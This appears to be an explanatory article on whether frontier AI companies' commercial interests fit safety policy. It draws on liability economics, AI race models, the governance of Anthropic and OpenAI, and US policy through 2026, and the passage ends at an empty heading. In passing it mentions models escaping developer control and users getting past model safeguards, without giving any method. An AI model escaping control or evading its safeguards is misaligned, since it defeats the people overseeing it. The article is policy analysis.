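# Do AI companies' commercial interests match safety-oriented government policy, and what makes firms act against their interests?

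## What does it mean for a company to act against its interests?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in almost any field. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many researchers and some governments want these firms to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and sometimes hold a model back, each of which takes money or time. How much a government can safely leave to the firms depends on how willing they are to do these things anyway. This is hard to judge from outside because a company has good reason to call something a sacrifice even if it would have done it for profit.

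### Where the money comes from

Google and Meta fund their models largely from advertising, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. Anthropic sells mostly to other companies, which pay for its Claude models largely by usage. About 250 customers spent $10 million or more with it in the year to September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). OpenAI started with the public, through its chatbot ChatGPT. It counts 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. But businesses now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, its president, Greg Brockman, said in The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority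 of sales* (2026).

Anthropic's main expense is computing. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. It holds $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. But many of its bills are fixed while its revenue depends on usage, so even slower growth could strain its cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights this risk from the company's filing with the stock-market regulator.

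This is why investors matter so much. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of roughly $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Exame. In September it tried to raise $30 billion but found too little demand. It cut the target to $20 billion and postponed its own share sale from 2026 to the first half of 2027. A company in that position has to care how investors will react to a delayed model or a costly new rule, long before any loss shows in its accounts. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell freely, and the co-founders up to 365, so the share price during 2027 will matter a lot to some of the people who decide what to release.

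### Three levels of interest

A firm's commercial interest is whatever raises the money its owners can expect from it. An act can lower that money over one period and raise it over another, so it helps to distinguish three levels of interest: this quarter's revenue, the firm's long-run value, and the whole industry's shared interest in avoiding a disaster or a harsh law.

This quarter's revenue is the easiest of a company's interests to see. Holding back a finished model for a month lowers it, and so does turning away a large customer.

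A firm's long-run value is all the profit it is likely to make over its life, with later profit counting for less. Safety spending can raise that value even while it lowers current revenue. Anthropic, for example, courts business customers by stressing its care about safety, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nobody can observe long-run value directly, and the share price is only the market's volatile estimate of it. Anthropic was valued at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and at about $1.4 trillion twelve days later, according to Exame. Its prospects over decades are unlikely to have fallen by almost a third in that time.

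Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could expose Anthropic to public anger and sweeping regulation, even if its own models had done no harm. Every developer therefore gains when its rivals are careful, but it gains slightly more if it alone is careless. A firm that benefits from others' restraint without exercising any itself is a free rider, and fear of free riders makes firms reluctant to go first. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as a promise to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow its development only if the whole industry does.

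Some harm falls outside all three levels because it is an external cost, meaning harm to others that a firm causes but does not pay for. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm to patients does not appear in the developer's accounts unless a court orders the developer to pay damages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to warn investors, but it does show the limits of commercial interest. Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of the harm, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic lists them among its risks.

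The discussion so far has treated the firm as a single party with a single financial interest, which is a simplification. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept such a high offer even if they distrusted Musk, but a public benefit charter could have required them to weigh other things. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors may value Anthropic's stock less for this reason.

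Anthropic's charter allows the company to make a choice that loses money but does not require it to. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, directly elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose. Founders with this much control could give up billions for a cause they believe in and get what they wanted, but they would still have acted against the firm's commercial interest, because that interest concerns the owners' money rather than anyone's wishes.

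### What safety policy consists of

Safety-oriented policy is government action meant to lower the risk of severe harm from AI. Policy meant to speed AI up, or to win markets for it, is a different thing, even when the same officials announce both on the same day. Its main tools are these:

- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish or report what it knows about a model's dangers and how it plans to handle them.
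- Testing rules oblige it to find out, usually before release, whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.
- Outside audit has an independent examiner check the developer's claims.
- Security rules set how well a developer must protect a model's weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
- Liability makes a developer pay the people whom its model harms, and so turns part of the external cost into a cost of its own.
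- A power to block a release lets officials keep a model off the market until the developer has dealt with a danger.
- Export controls limit which foreign buyers can get advanced chips or models.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write them into law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no set penalty if the firm breaks it. The best-known example is the set of promises that leading developers made at the White House in 2023. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models,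 found twelve such frameworks. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. It often begins under a regulatory threat, which is the chance, as firms perceive it, that a binding rule will follow if they do not act themselves. Firms can influence binding rules too. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A firm's support for a law is weak evidence that it is acting against its interests unless we know how the law would affect its competitors. In the United States, firms also care about which government makes the rule. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on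 the same matter. Floor preemption sets a national minimum but leaves stricter state laws in place, so it is much less useful to a company that wants to escape the strictest state's rules.

### Three tests

A safety measure that a firm has adopted must pass three tests before it counts as evidence that firms can be brought to act against their interests.

Judging whether a company acted against its interests requires knowing the net cost of the act, after subtracting whatever the firm gained or kept by acting. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's charter will come when public benefit "becomes costly", and the same holds for any promise. Anyone claiming that an act was costly should also specify whether they mean short-term revenue or long-run value. Delaying a model reduces this quarter's revenue but may protect long-run value if the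 model would have caused a scandal.

*Would the firm have done it anyway?* Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without the law, the threat or the campaign. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards presumably made the public safer, but self-preservation could also explain them, since a developer whose product had helped to start an epidemic might not survive the year. The same problem arises with groups of firms. If members of a voluntary programme have fewer accidents than non-members, the programme may have worked, or it may only look effective because careful firms were the ones that joined, which researchers call a selection effect.

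One test of whether a company has acted against its interests is whether the commitment lasts after the pressure eases. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not binding, and critics say the company has abandoned it. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." We can judge that promise only in a later quarter when keeping it is expensive.

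It is fair to say that a firm acted against its interests if all the evidence of the expected payoff pointed to a loss and the firm went ahead, even if the decision later turned out well. That evidence must come from something other than the act itself, such as a forecast made beforehand, an internal memo, or the choice of a rival in the same position. Otherwise, long-run value can be stretched to include reputation, staff morale and the goodwill of future regulators until every act counts as self-interested. Independent evidence is often missing, and the case is then unclear.

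### The tests on an invented firm

A hypothetical AI developer, Larch, sells a model to banks and hospitals. One autumn, its largest customers, who bring in $300 million of profit a year, refuse to renew their contracts unless an outside laboratory checks every new version for security holes before release. The following March, Larch announces that it will have these checks done. The laboratory charges $15 million a year, and the wait costs Larch another $40 million in profit. Its chief executive says that Larch has put safety before profit, and doesn't mention the customers' refusal.

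Larch spends $55 million and keeps $300 million, so it is $245 million a year better off than if it had refused. The measure therefore fails the test of cost. It also fails the second test, because almost any firm with those customers would have done the same. If a senator had written to Larch in February to urge outside checks, she could not take credit for them.

The third test can only be applied later. Suppose that after two years the banks lose interest and drop the clause from their contracts. If Larch cancels the checks that month, customer demand was what kept them in place. If it keeps paying $55 million a year when nobody asks it to, that is far better evidence of acting against its interests than the announcement was.

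Suppose Larch also has a chatbot for the public, whose users have never heard of the laboratory, and spends a further $10 million a year to have that model checked as well. No contract explains this extra spending. With real companies, too, the part of a measure that may go against their interests is the part that exceeds what buyers had already demanded.

### Persuasion, bargaining and compulsion

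Larch might have the chatbot checked because a researcher showed its managers that the model could help burglars pick targets, which they had not known. Such persuasion changes what the people in charge believe about the facts, about where their interest lies or about what is right. It does not change what the company would lose by refusing.

Or perhaps the senator had a bill ready and let it be known that she would drop it if developers arranged checks voluntarily. This is bargaining under threat, because Larch can still refuse but would then face the bill. Customers, workers and insurers can also bargain this way, and a bargain can include a reward, such as a public contract. Once the threat has been made, giving in may be the profitable choice, so Larch's decision has to be compared with its interests before anyone applied pressure. Otherwise, no firm that yielded to a threat could count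 as having acted against its interests.

Larch is compelled when the law requires the check and a court or an agency can enforce it. Its obedience is then little evidence of its character, but may be strong evidence of the law's effect if Larch was not already doing the checks. Compulsion is not always clearly distinct from bargaining, because if the fine for skipping a $10 million check is $2 million, Larch may treat the fine as a fee and pay it every year.

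## When does safety pay for an AI company, and when does it not?

A company that pays a fine every year because obeying the law would cost more is comparing costs. It can make the same comparison for any safety measure, whether or not a law requires it.

Call the direct cost of the measure c: salaries, computing time, outside testers. Call the loss from delay d, which is mostly business that goes to a rival while the firm is still testing. Against these costs the firm sets b, the extra sales and goodwill that a safer product brings. It also saves something if the measure prevents a disaster. Suppose the measure cuts the yearly probability of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would do harm H, and there is a chance λ that the firm would have to pay for it. Shareholders can lose the whole value of their company, V, but no more than that, so their bill is the smaller of H and V, written min(H, V).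 A firm that looks only at money takes the measure if

c + d < b + λ·Δp·min(H, V)

The test for society is different. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which here is Δp·H. This test excludes λ and V. It also excludes part of d, because a customer who leaves for a rival still gets a model.

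### A fictional developer

Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. A safety measure would halve that chance, so Δp is 0.0005. It would cost $2 billion a year, including the cost of delay. No customer would pay extra for it, so b is zero.

The measure would spare the public 0.0005 × $5 trillion, or $2.5 billion, in harm a year, which is more than its $2 billion annual cost. The firm would save at most 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $0.5 billion a year, even if it were certain to be held liable. It therefore turns the measure down, because it is $1.5 billion a year better off without it. If courts would make the firm pay only one time in five, its saving from the measure falls to $0.1 billion a year.

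Suppose instead that the accident would do only $25 billion of harm but has a 1 in 5 chance of happening each year, and that the same $2 billion measure halves that chance. The expected harm avoided is again $2.5 billion. This time the firm can afford to pay for all the harm, so if it expects to have to, it will buy the measure even if nobody requires it. A profit-minded company will therefore work harder to prevent frequent, moderate accidents than rare, enormous ones, even where the expected harm is the same.

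### Harms larger than the firm

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would bring $100,000 in damages exactly like one that would bring $30,000, so he takes too little care. He may also do too much of the dangerous activity. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. For an AI company, the equivalent choice is whether to train a more powerful model at all.

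The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm escapes liability entirely. If a court would count the $2 billion measure as proper care, taking it would free the fictional developer from its whole expected penalty of 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, instead of half of it. That is still less than the measure costs. The developer would have to be worth $2 trillion before it took the measure under negligence, and $4 trillion under strict liability. Negligence also depends on a court knowing what counted as proper care, which is hard with a technology that changes every few months. A firm that has taken proper care pays nothing for the harm that happens anyway, so the rule does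 little to stop it from running a business that is too dangerous even when run well.

Victims would probably collect much less than V. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster bad enough to bring a trillion-dollar lawsuit would wipe out most of those profits, leaving cash and equipment. Shavell (2005) looked at minimum asset requirements, which would bar anyone who does not own enough to pay for the harm from engaging in a dangerous activity. If the minimum had to match a $5 trillion harm, no developer would come close to meeting it. Insurance does not fill the gap by itself, since a firm has little reason to pay premiums for losses it would never bear.

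The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the message, let alone whose model it was. For harms like that, λ is close to zero and the developer's wealth hardly matters.

### Racing

The cost of delay can outweigh everything else in the formula, and a company does not control it, because it depends on what rivals do. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic in effect put the market open to it at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. A firm that believes both things will think even a month's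 delay very expensive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that competition can distort whatever profit motive there is for safe AI, and quotes the warning in OpenAI's founding charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety is lost when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

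Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But with n teams, it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at s = μ/(e·n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team picks 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two rivals are only half as hostile, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

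*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling firms that divide limited resources between being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work, and making it safe. In the model, the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It would also give them a genuine commercial reason to ask for rules that bind every firm.

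The models differ on whether a greater danger slows competitors down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not. A catastrophe would hit both competitors whoever caused it, so its size does not affect either one's decision to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk does slow them down. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger begins when the more advanced of their AI systems gets ahead of what that research can handle. The leading firm can therefore lower the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up.

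In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether AI firms can sustain a joint slowdown depends on the disaster rate. Let α be how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how fast its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while. Between these cutoffs, either racing or a joint slowdown can last. In one illustration, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the disaster rate is 0.9, so both firms would earn more if both held back. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up, ends up about 1.5% poorer than if it had raced throughout. That is a small loss for a firm that cares at all about the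 public, though its size depends on numbers chosen for illustration.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In the 2013 model, when teams can see each other's skill, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This raises the risk with two bitter rivals from 50% to two-thirds. Teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one firm breaks a slowdown, the other can start racing too, so the first firm gains more the longer it can hide a better model. Real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the later model is probably the better guide here.

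Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies' progress from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Each firm considers only a third of the danger that its speed adds, but competition for the commercial prize accounts for most of the difference. Restraint by one firm achieves much less than a common limit because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every firm to devote a quarter of its computing to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk under racing only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that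 provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

Gan's figures are not forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the firms in his model would race at the speed he had assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the firms race at that speed.

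All this theory assumes a large prize for coming first, and there may not be one. A critic of the race metaphor, writing in Lawfare, argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up. If that is right, a month's delay hurts a company less than executives fear. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may push firms to release too early, but may also lead them to delay release and learn from a rival's experiments.

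A little evidence comes from experiments with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more money immediately but built up a risk to the player, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's conduct and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices, which a taste for risk alone could not explain. Because the risk fell on the player who took it, competition seems to encourage unsafe choices even when they don't harm others. Companies may behave differently, though, because they have boards, lawyers and customers.

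According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), rival companies find it easier to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if all of them are careful, and lose a lot if none are. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by neglecting safety while its rivals are careful. Having many committed customers helps with these last two conditions, because a company whose customers will stay through a month's delay loses little by delaying.

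### The commercial case for safety

Customers hardly appear in the race models, and Gan leaves sales out of the goals of the companies in his model. But customers give Anthropic and OpenAI reasons to be careful that are unrelated to catastrophe.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's largest customers certainly have the power to insist on them. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* puts total revenue for those months at more than $33 billion, so the five spent around $8 billion. If they asked for a security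 measure costing $100 million, Anthropic would be foolish to refuse. In the prospectus, Anthropic also presents its mission as an advantage in hiring, which matters because a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads.

How much safety pays depends on the buyer. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of people in industry, government and civil society for *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). They expect businesses and governments to be more cautious customers than consumers. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and much of the risk may fall on other people. The researchers also worry about models that a company keeps for its own use, because no customer can complain and outsiders may not know the models exist. This problem grows as developers hand more of their research to their own models.

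A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its files or delete its records, but it won't pay much to lower the chance that a stranger uses the same model to design a virus. Amodei's argument is strongest when the same engineering meets a customer's needs and also reduces wider risks. For example, training a model not to exceed a bank's instructions should also make it less likely to escape its developer's control. The argument is weakest for misuse, because a model that helps a dangerous customer is doing what that customer wants.

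AI companies' shared interest in avoiding a disaster can give them all a reason to want a common rule without giving any of them enough reason to act first. Suppose there are five developers like the fictional one, each worth $1 trillion, and a disaster at any of them would ruin all five. The $2 billion measure at one firm would save the five together 0.0005 × $5 trillion, or $2.5 billion, so as a group they should buy it. But the firm that pays for it would save only $0.5 billion, which is less than the measure costs.

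### From wrong answers to catastrophes

Markets deal best with harm that falls quickly on someone who can take his business elsewhere.

| Harm | Who suffers | How well the market handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | The customer, usually at once | Well: customers notice and switch |
| Leaked data, or an AI agent that an attacker hijacks | The customer, sometimes months later | Fairly well for large buyers with security staff, worse for small ones |
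| Bad medical advice or unhealthy dependence on a chatbot | The user, who may not notice | Poorly, apart from lawsuits and bad press |
| Fraud and fake intimate images | People who never bought the product | Badly: victims have no contract to cancel and may not trace the source |
| A virus made with a model's help, or loss of control over a model | Potentially everyone | Hardly at all beyond the firm's fear for its own survival |

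The table's order is approximate. A scandal over one teenager can hurt a company more than a thousand frauds that nobody traces, and fear for its own survival can strongly motivate a firm that thinks the danger is near. But the case for government action gets stronger further down the table. A law on the accuracy of code assistants would mostly require what developers already do, while a law about engineered viruses would require things that the market does not pay for.

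### Can a company's charter change the sum?

The formula assumes that directors care only about shareholders' money, but directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to. In the fictional case, $4 trillion of the $5 trillion harm would go uncompensated, and the measure prevents an average of $2 billion a year of that uncompensated harm. To close their $1.5 billion gap, directors would have to treat a dollar of harm to strangers as worth 75 cents of their shareholders' money. Anthropic has warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But nothing obliges its directors to value a dollar of harm to strangers at 75 cents rather than five cents.

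Whether an AI company will accept a costly delay for safety depends on who its directors are and who can remove them. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust vote through a single share that gives them no financial stake and that they cannot sell, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That makes them less likely than ordinary shareholders to fight such a delay. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks its members look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. For now, the Trust is probably better at protecting founders who want to spend money on safety than at restraining founders who don't.

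The founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, so each of them personally loses less when the share price falls. They still aren't indifferent to the price, because a founder who expects her foundation to save lives has a reason to want the money.

OpenAI gives a charity more formal power. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this requirement is stronger than Anthropic's charter. But most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so a delay that hurts the company also reduces what the foundation can give away.

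The nonprofit's power has failed before. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The board had complained about his candour, not a dangerous product, so a clear safety dispute might go differently. Still, directors who want to hold back a model need staff to stay and investors to keep paying for computers, and a charter can't guarantee either.

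## What does the US government want from AI companies?

Directors who want to hold back a model could do so more easily if the government made their rivals wait too. The US government could do that, but it also wants other things from AI companies. The White House wants them to stay ahead of China and keep an investment boom going, and the armed forces want to use their models. Security officials worry that those models could make attacks easier, mainly on computer networks but also with engineered diseases. Elected politicians have to answer to voters who dislike data centres and fear losing their jobs. These aims conflict, because an extra month of testing reassures security officials but looks to the White House like time for China to catch up.

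### From revocation to voluntary review

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order made developers share their safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and Republicans and the industry thought he had overreached. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. He took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

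Trump introduced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (full text in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House told agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider how a state regulates AI before giving that state money. It also acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well, and proposed a military-led research programme on understanding and controlling them, because commanders can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The White House therefore supported safety research mainly as a way to make AI more usable.

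Trump next targeted state AI laws. Supporters of preemption had failed to get it into the annual defence bill in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

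A president can't repeal a state law by himself, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that, according to EPIC, dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

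In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of legislative proposals with 27 recommendations. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, prepared them, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Sacks had summed up the administration's concerns as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). He didn't list catastrophic risk, and the framework comes closest to addressing it when it recommends that security agencies learn enough about frontier models to plan for their dangers, partly by consulting the developers.

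By May the White House was considering stronger measures. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Sacks, who had left his post by then, and other technology leaders had reportedly just called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

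The June order set up a voluntary review in which a developer can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify.

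*Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) calls this a notable shift for an administration that had been nearly hands-off. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini were more worried about how it would work. Officials have no deadline for replying and need to share test results only "as appropriate", so a developer may struggle to plan a release or contest a decision.

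The review was also less voluntary than it looked, and closer to bargaining under threat. The government had recently put export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on one of its models. Axios describes a summer of export-control threats and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic got the go-ahead before wide release, though the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. A developer that had watched what happened to Anthropic had good reason to cooperate.

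### Trump rejects a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Altman said they would need the government's help with international coordination. Trump refused, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a slowdown would please China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race and that he would rather the companies take the lead on safety, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Sacks told the developers to "go ahead" and slow down if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

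Sacks's answer shows that the White House and the AI companies worry about different kinds of delay. An AI company loses as much when a customer leaves for an American rival as when he leaves for a Chinese one, but only the second loss matters much to the White House. Sacks was offering the developers the kind of slowdown they fear most, in which one company pauses alone. If Anthropic did that, it would suffer, but the effect on the country would be small. The developers were asking for a shared slowdown, which is the kind the White House fears most. If a law slows every American developer equally, none of them loses ground to the others, but a Chinese company may gain on them all.

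At the end of September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with the June order, which is also voluntary but provides for the government to examine the models. Under the Accord, the companies hire their own examiners. On the same day Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for every kind of AI, so the new term doesn't imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

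The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", according to Trump's announcement, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's research arm and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

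The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is also expected to look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and at what the government could do about them with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton believes "the risk of not being first is high". In early December officials met the companies to discuss the next steps under the Accord, and the companies promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

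### The case for a light touch

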